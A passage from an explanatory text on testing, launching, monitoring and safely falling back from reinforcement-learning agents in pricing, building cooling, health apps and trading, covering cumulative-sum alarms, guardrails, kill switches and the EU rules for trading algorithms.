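Chen and colleagues' earlier result was that randomising by product tends to overstate a gain when products share a full warehouse. They also prove that switchbacks tend to understate it. Both results apply when the new policy corrects forecasts that were too low on average, under certain conditions on demand and capacity. Under these conditions, a company that can run both tests could treat the results as a rough range for the true gain. If the new forecasts have the same average but smaller errors, switchbacks tend to overstate the gain, and randomising by product is nearly accurate when there are many products.

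Chen and colleagues also consider randomly assigning each product to a policy each day. In simulations based on sales records from 898 fresh-food stores, this often reduced the error from randomising by product, but carryover could make the estimated gain too low. The switchback results varied much more than the others because a seven-day test switches only a few times. Chen and colleagues recommend randomising by product when warehouse space is plentiful, and by product and day when space is tight and the average forecasts differ a lot.

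### Zalando's 23 tests

Zalando ran 23 A/B tests of its discount system in 12 countries during sales campaigns in 2023 and 2024. Birr and colleagues randomised articles instead of customers, so no two customers saw different prices for the same item. They assigned articles in clusters to limit substitution between similar ones. The comparison group kept the previous discounts, which staff had partly set by hand. The system only had to perform as well as the old process, because it also cut the time needed to set prices from hours to minutes.

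Profit rose by 6 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.79 to 11.03 percent. The effects on revenue and on sales after returns were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The tests covered 6.2 million articles, probably counting many more than once. If the articles were independent and varied by 50 percent, the standard error would be about 0.04 percent. The published interval implies about 2.6 percent, or 65 times as much. Fashion sales vary far more than that from article to article, and the system's effect differed between countries, so adding more articles to the same few campaigns would not have narrowed the interval much.

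In Germany, profit rose 16.7 percent. Birr and colleagues suggest the system works better in large markets with more data. But a result that stands out among many is also likely to be partly due to luck, so the 6 percent average is a safer forecast.

### Full launch

A full launch applies the new policy to the whole market for the first time, and the gain can differ from the one in the test. Shekhar and Howard recommend launching gradually, and only after the policy has passed the live test and a daily review of its guardrails. If the gain shrinks as the agent's share of the market rises from 10 to 50 percent, part of the early gain probably came from making results worse for units still under the old policy.

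After its test, DiDi extended the new policy to its whole Brazilian market. Zhang and colleagues report that the improvements continued but give no figures from after the launch. Such improvements are hard to measure once no passengers remain under the old policy.

Some reactions also take longer than a test, as the rival's did when it matched the shop's price cut after a week.

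## Monitoring and fallback in live operation

The company has to keep checking the agent for as long as it runs, and it needs a fallback, either a simpler rule or a person, to take over when a check fails. The best-documented safeguards come from building cooling and a health app. They show how a company can notice a failure and take back control, but not how often simulator-trained policies fail, because the agents there learned from real data.

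### Four signals

Suppose the shop's simulator is right, so the agent charges 30, sells 40 units a day and earns 800. The owner can watch four kinds of signal.

| Signal | Example in the shop | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The recorded unit cost drops from 10 to 0 overnight | A broken data feed, or a change outside the business |
| Actions | The price jumps from 30 to 48 | A software fault, or a situation the agent never met in training |
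| Prediction errors | The simulator forecasts 40 sales and the shop makes 20 | Model mismatch, or drift that affects sales at the current price |
| Reward against a baseline group | Branches under the agent earn 500 a day and branches on the old rule earn 600 | A policy worse than the one it replaced, whatever the cause |

Input checks are the fastest because they don't depend on customers. If the cost feed wrongly lists the product's cost as zero, the agent charges 25, and the shop earns 750 a day instead of 800. Random variation in sales could hide a loss of 50 a day for weeks, while a check on the cost feed would find the error the same morning.

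*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes such checks for the building controller mentioned earlier, which Google and DeepMind built with the equipment company Trane. The team found missing readings, impossible values, sensors stuck on one number, and sensors whose units differed from those in the safety limits. Software caught many of these faults, but people found others only by watching the agent closely or after the building's own system had shut it out.

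Comparing two records of the same quantity is especially useful. When a single chiller was running, the sensor on the chiller and the sensor on the shared water pipe should have given about the same temperature. Over time the readings drifted apart, and they jumped when the chiller sensors were recalibrated. A shop can likewise compare the stock in its database with the stock on its shelves.

The company should monitor which actions took effect as well as which ones the agent chose. Oralytics, a phone app that encourages dental patients to brush their teeth, uses an agent to decide twice a day whether to send each participant a prompt. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) reports a fault in which the agent worked properly, but the program that collected its decisions stopped waiting for them too soon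 and sent some participants a blank schedule. Clinic staff noticed on a dashboard that few participants had any prompts scheduled, which a check on the agent's decisions alone would not have shown.

According to Zhang and colleagues, DiDi monitors its simulator-trained hold policy in Brazil by tracking the share of orders at each hold level, hold times, completed trips, drivers' income and cancellations. It also keeps earlier versions of the policy so it can return to one if an alarm goes off. The study does not report any case in which DiDi used these controls.

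### A cumulative-sum alarm

One bad day proves little, because sales vary by chance. A cumulative-sum alarm adds up small shortfalls until they are too large to be a coincidence. Suppose the owner expects 40 sales a day and wants to know if the average falls to 36. The procedure is:

1. Start a running total at 0.
2. Every evening, add 38 minus the day's sales. The 38 is halfway between 40 and 36.
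3. If the total is negative, set it back to 0.
4. If the total exceeds 31.6, raise the alarm. Restart from 0 after finding the cause.

If the shop sells 34, 41, 30 and 33 units on four successive days, the running total goes to 4, 1, 9 and 14. The threshold of 31.6 is five standard deviations of daily sales, which is a common choice. The standard deviation is about 6.3 if purchases are independent and average 40 a day.

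A standard approximation gives the average wait for an alarm:

wait = (e^(−x) + x − 1) / (2m²/σ²), where x = 2m(h + 1.166σ)/σ²

Here m is the average daily change in the total before any reset to 0, σ is the standard deviation of daily sales, and h is the threshold. The term 1.166σ allows for the total moving in daily jumps. In the shop, σ² is 40 and h + 1.166σ is 31.6 + 7.4 = 39.

If average sales have fallen to 36, the total rises by an average of 2 a day, so m is 2 and x = 2 × 2 × 39/40 = 3.9. The average wait for an alarm is then (0.02 + 3.9 − 1)/0.2, or about 15 days. If sales still average 40, m is −2 and x is −3.9, so the average wait for a false alarm is (49.4 − 3.9 − 1)/0.2, or about 220 days.

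The owner can trade speed against false alarms by moving the threshold:

| Threshold | Days to detect a fall from 40 to 36 | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 59 |
| 31.6 | 15 | 220 |
| 50 | 24 | 1,500 |

An alarm with the same false-alarm rate that reacted only to single bad days would take about 42 days to detect the fall. Large failures are detected much sooner. If customers buy 20 units at a price of 30, as in the shop with a slope of 4, the total rises by 18 a day and passes the threshold in about two days.

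The calculation assumes that sales on different days are independent and that the expected level is constant. Real sales vary with the weekday and the weather, so the owner should replace the 40 with a forecast for each day. Several slow days in a row, perhaps from bad weather, would still cause extra false alarms. The owner also needs a second total for unexpected increases, since strong demand may justify a higher price. Running both totals roughly halves the time between false alarms.

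Recalibration can keep this alarm from detecting a slow decline. Suppose daily sales fall by 1 unit each month and the owner refits the simulator monthly. The expected level then follows sales down and is never more than about 1 unit too high. A constant error of that size takes about 80 days to trigger the alarm. A second alarm that always compares sales with the forecast made on launch day would detect the accumulated decline.

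### What the agent's own data cannot show

Prediction errors can be measured only for actions the agent takes, so an alarm based on them would have missed the wrong price in the shop's recalibration loop.

Luo and colleagues found a related failure before their agent took control. Their network predicted energy use well, but its predictions didn't depend on the controller's actions. The old controller had made nearly the same choices every day, so the weather and the demand for cooling were enough to predict energy use. Such a model can't help anyone choose a setting, because it doesn't predict how the setting affects energy use.

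The team found the fault by changing one action at a time in the network's input and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers instead of one wastes energy when a building needs little cooling but saves energy when it needs a lot. The team wrote a few dozen such tests, combined them into one score, and made that score the main criterion for releasing a new model. To raise the score, they removed most of the input data and trained only on records from the agent's own control, although the old controller had produced about ten times as many. They accepted that this sometimes increased ordinary prediction error. A retailer could similarly check that its simulator predicts lower sales at a higher price, though such tests cover only effects that somebody already understands.

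A small group kept on the old rule supplies data that the agent does not. Suppose the owner has 20 branches like the shop, 18 under the agent at a price of 30 and two at the old price of 20. Sales in the agent's branches fall from 40 units a day to 20. As in the earlier example of invisible drift, this could mean that bargain hunters have replaced the ordinary customers or that there is a general slump:

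| Cause | Sales at 30 | Profit at 30 | Sales at 20 | Profit at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain hunters | 20 | 400 | 60 | 600 |
| General slump | 20 | 400 | 40 | 400 |

The two baseline branches distinguish the causes without a special trial and show whether switching back would help. Switching back would earn 200 a day more per branch if the customers are bargain hunters, but nothing extra in a slump. In a milder slump, where every branch loses a tenth of its sales, the agent's branches each earn 720 a day and the baseline branches 540. A sales alarm would correctly detect the drop, but returning to the old price would lose 180 a day per branch. The decision to switch should therefore depend on the difference in earnings between the groups, not on the level of sales.

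While the agent works well, the two branches give up a total of 400 a day, or 2.5 percent of what the 20 branches could earn. In return, the owner can estimate the agent's advantage each week with a standard error of about 24 a day per branch, if the branches vary independently. That is precise enough to detect the loss of an advantage of 200 within a week.

Comparing the agent's branches with the baseline group won't reveal every problem either. If a rival responds to the agent by cutting prices across the city, the baseline branches lose customers as well, so the comparison may look healthy while every branch does worse. The comparison also gives no information about prices that neither pricing rule uses, such as the price of 45 at which people start buying the product as a gift.

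An owner with one shop can alternate between the agent and the old policy instead of assigning them to different branches. Luo and colleagues switched daily between the agent and the old controller, and discarded the first two hours after each switch because the previous controller's decisions still affected the building. The owner can also keep some randomness in the policy. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, plan a health trial in which the agent must send an activity suggestion with a probability between 10 and 90 percent. If the shop charged the old price on a random tenth of days, it would lose an average of 20 a day and collect about ten days of data at that price every 100 days.

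### Guardrails on actions and outcomes

A guardrail is a fixed limit that the agent may not cross. The company can guarantee limits on the agent's actions, but not on their outcomes. If the shop's software rejects any price below 18 or above 32, no error in the policy can make the shop charge 48. A rule that daily profit must be at least 500 cannot prevent a bad day, because the owner learns only in the evening that profit fell short.

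Luo and colleagues' agent always stayed within its 59 limits on actions, but it stayed within its 24 limits on outcomes, such as water temperature, only as far as its predictions were right.

DiDi's system caps how long it can hold an order, so a policy mistake cannot delay the order indefinitely. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a home-heating agent whose software blocked any thermostat setting below 17 °C. This limit protects residents from settings that are too low, but it would not keep the home warm if the boiler failed.

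Limits can also be too tight. In the cooling project, some limits contradicted one another and left the agent with no permitted action. Comparisons showed that the old controller sometimes took sensible actions that the new limits forbade. The building managers had never had to write down their limits, and the team had to correct the limits during the project. A company can find some of these errors before launch by checking its past decisions against the proposed limits. If past decisions broke a limit on many ordinary days, either the limit is wrong or those decisions were unsafe.

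Limits that are too loose offer little protection, so Google started with narrow ones in its data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018) write in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the company deliberately gave up some energy savings for safety and planned to widen the limits as the technology matured. The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent over nine months, which they attribute to more training data. They compared the system with its own past performance, not with a group still under the old rules, so other changes may have contributed.

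### Switching the agent off and on

Google's data-centre system checks each instruction twice, once in the cloud against the operators' limits and again in the data centre's local control system. If the agent breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a sudden jolt. Operators can also return to the old rules at any time. Gamble and Gao report that the system ran safely for months in several data centres, but not how often any of these safeguards were used. Their account is therefore good evidence that a company can run an agent with such controls, but weaker evidence that each control works.

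The later system for commercial buildings made the old controller the default. The building accepted the agent's recommendations only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the old controller automatically if the agent exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action, so the building still had a working controller if the agent crashed. Google's team and Trane could each switch the agent off by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the agent could resume.

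The owner of the 20 branches could write similar rules:

- If the agent proposes a price outside 18 to 32, or proposes none, keep yesterday's price and notify a person.
- If the agent's branches earn at least 50 a day less than the baseline branches over a full week, return all branches to the old rule.
- Let the owner switch the agent off at any time, for any reason.
- Let only a person switch it back on.

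With an advantage of 200 and a standard error of 24, the second rule would almost never stop an agent that is working well by chance. If the agent's branches began to earn 200 less than the others, the rule would stop it after about a week. A limit on a single day's loss could stop the agent sooner in a disaster, but it would cause more false alarms.

Before returning the agent to service, the company should find out what went wrong, fix it and test the new version under the conditions that caused the failure. The agent could then restart in a few branches, as in a first launch. Gazi and colleagues describe real-world reinforcement learning as a cycle of deployment, analysis and redeployment, with people overseeing the analysis and revisions.

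A full shutdown also stops the data that would show when the agent is safe to use again. If the loss is bearable, the owner can leave the agent in charge of two branches, which reverses the roles of the two groups. This is unsuitable when the agent's failures endanger people or break the law.

### Fallbacks in a health trial

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public record of fallbacks in use. It describes the Oralytics trial, which ran with 79 participants from September 2023 to July 2024. Each participant used the app for 70 days, and the agent updated its policy every Sunday. The trial's rules discouraged improvised changes, so the team had to decide in advance what would happen when something broke.

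Every morning, the agent's software produced a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days. The first day of the schedule used the participant's current data. The next two weeks used the latest data in place of values that were not yet available, and every later prompt had a 50 percent chance of being sent. If the system went down, the phone continued with the last schedule it had received.

| Fallback | Cause | Days used | Participants affected each day |
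|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the last schedule on the phone | The agent's service went down | 4 | 23 or 24 |
| Choose each prompt with a 50 percent chance | The service could not read its database | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Store new data but do not learn from them | Data on app use did not arrive | 8 | 1 |

*(Counts from the record of engineering issues that Trella and colleagues published.)*

The fallbacks ran on 14 days and covered about 109 participant-days, roughly 2 percent of the trial. For most of those participant-days, the fallback was to keep the last schedule. All seven underlying incidents were engineering faults rather than harmful actions chosen by the agent, so the trial tested fallbacks for outages but not whether a company would notice a bad policy and replace it in time.

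The team also sorted alerts by severity. A red alert meant participants might receive far too many or too few prompts, or the software was failing to save data. A yellow alert meant the agent could not learn or personalise properly. Both triggered an immediate email, but yellow alerts were less urgent because a fallback was already covering the gap. Green issues needed only a written record for the later analysis. In one yellow case, the agent could not get data on a participant's app use because new participants had pushed requests above a limit. The engineers fixed this by requesting the data more efficiently.

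Trella and colleagues reported no red alerts caused by the agent up to spring 2024. Despite the safeguards, an engineering fault spoiled the saved data of seven participants, and the team had to leave them out of its analysis.

Falling back on random prompts suits a trial in which an unnecessary prompt does little harm, but a shop that chose random prices during an outage could lose a lot of money. Sending each branch a week of prices in advance is easier for a business to copy, because the branches could keep trading if the central software failed.

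### How a fallback can fail

The baseline that a shop falls back on may be out of date. Suppose the unit cost has risen from 10 to 18 since the owner last set prices by hand. The agent now charges 34 and earns 512 a day. If an alarm returns the shop to the old price of 20, it earns 2 on each of 60 units, or 120 a day. A baseline written as "cost plus 10" would charge 28 and earn 440. The company should store the baseline as a rule that responds to costs, and review it while the agent is running. Before the cooling tests, engineers tuned the old controller, which made it harder for the agent to beat and a better fallback.

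The fallback also takes over the agent's commitments. Suppose a faulty agent orders 900 units of a product that spoils after five days, and the owner switches it off the next morning. At the old price, the shop sells 300 units in time, and the other 600 spoil at a cost of 6,000. If delivery takes three days and the fallback rule counts only the units on the shelf, it may order another 60 each day while the 900 are on their way. A rule that repeats the agent's last action would be worse, because it would order another 900 units.

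Switching the agent off early matters most where its actions have lasting effects. In the cooling project, the chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. A fallback under the same limit may have to wait before it can reverse the agent's last choice. In pricing, customers who have learned to wait for a Friday discount may keep waiting after the discounts stop, and a rival that matched a price cut may not raise its price again.

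Too many automatic shutdown triggers can keep an agent switched off most of the time. Suppose the owner runs 20 independent alarms, each with a false alarm every 220 days on average, and any of them returns the shop to the old price for two weeks. The agent then runs for about 11 days before a false alarm stops it, so it is in control only 44 percent of the time. The owner could have most alarms notify a person, as Oralytics does, and reserve automatic shutdown for a broken guardrail or a clear loss against the baseline group.

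*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) proposes handing control of a power network to a conventional optimiser when the agent's uncertainty about its chosen action exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold using a separate collection of critical situations. If the collection has 200 situations and the operator accepts missing 5 percent, the fallback takes over in the 190 with the highest uncertainty. This method doesn't limit how often the fallback interrupts the agent in harmless situations, and a new kind of failure may not resemble anything in the collection.

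*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of fallbacks for a robot that has no safe action left. The robot stops, then tries backing up to its last safe position, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks a person to steer. Users must report how often each step occurs as well as the number of collisions, because a robot that avoids collisions by stopping constantly is useless. A pricing team should likewise report the share of days its agent was in control, since good results may come largely from the fallback.

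A fallback can also fail because nobody has used it for years. The employee who set the old prices may have left, or the old program may depend on a database that no longer exists. Using the old rule one day a month to keep it working would cost the shop 2,400 a year while the agent is ahead by 200 a day. The cooling tests ran the old controller every second day, though their purpose was a fair comparison. A held-out baseline group also keeps the old rule working, but it doesn't test what happens when all the other branches switch back at once, which may overload staff who are used to handling two branches on that rule.

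### Rules for trading algorithms

Financial trading has the most explicit legal requirements of this kind. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that use trading algorithms, whether or not the algorithms learn. A firm must test its algorithms for unintended behaviour in an environment separate from live trading. Before launch, it must set limits on the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the size of its positions, and the number of trading venues. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each launch and each substantial update.

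The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". To do this, it has to know which algorithm sent each order. If an algorithm has already bought 10,000 shares by mistake, the firm still owns them after cancelling its remaining orders, and somebody has to decide how to sell them.

Once a year, the firm must validate its systems and controls, including the cancellation function, and show that they can handle heavy traffic. It tests them at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This way, the firm rehearses its fallback under load. But doubling the volume doesn't show how other traders would respond to a new strategy, so a firm could pass the test with an algorithm that misjudges the market.

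The rules remained the basis for supervision in 2026. In February, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which interprets them. It advises firms to consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the regulation does not explicitly mention artificial intelligence, though supervisors expect firms to consider AI's influence in their annual reviews.

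Controls that the law requires can still be weak. After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined the automatic checks that firms apply to orders before sending them to the market. According to ESMA, most firms had these checks by 2024, but firms set them up differently and not always robustly.
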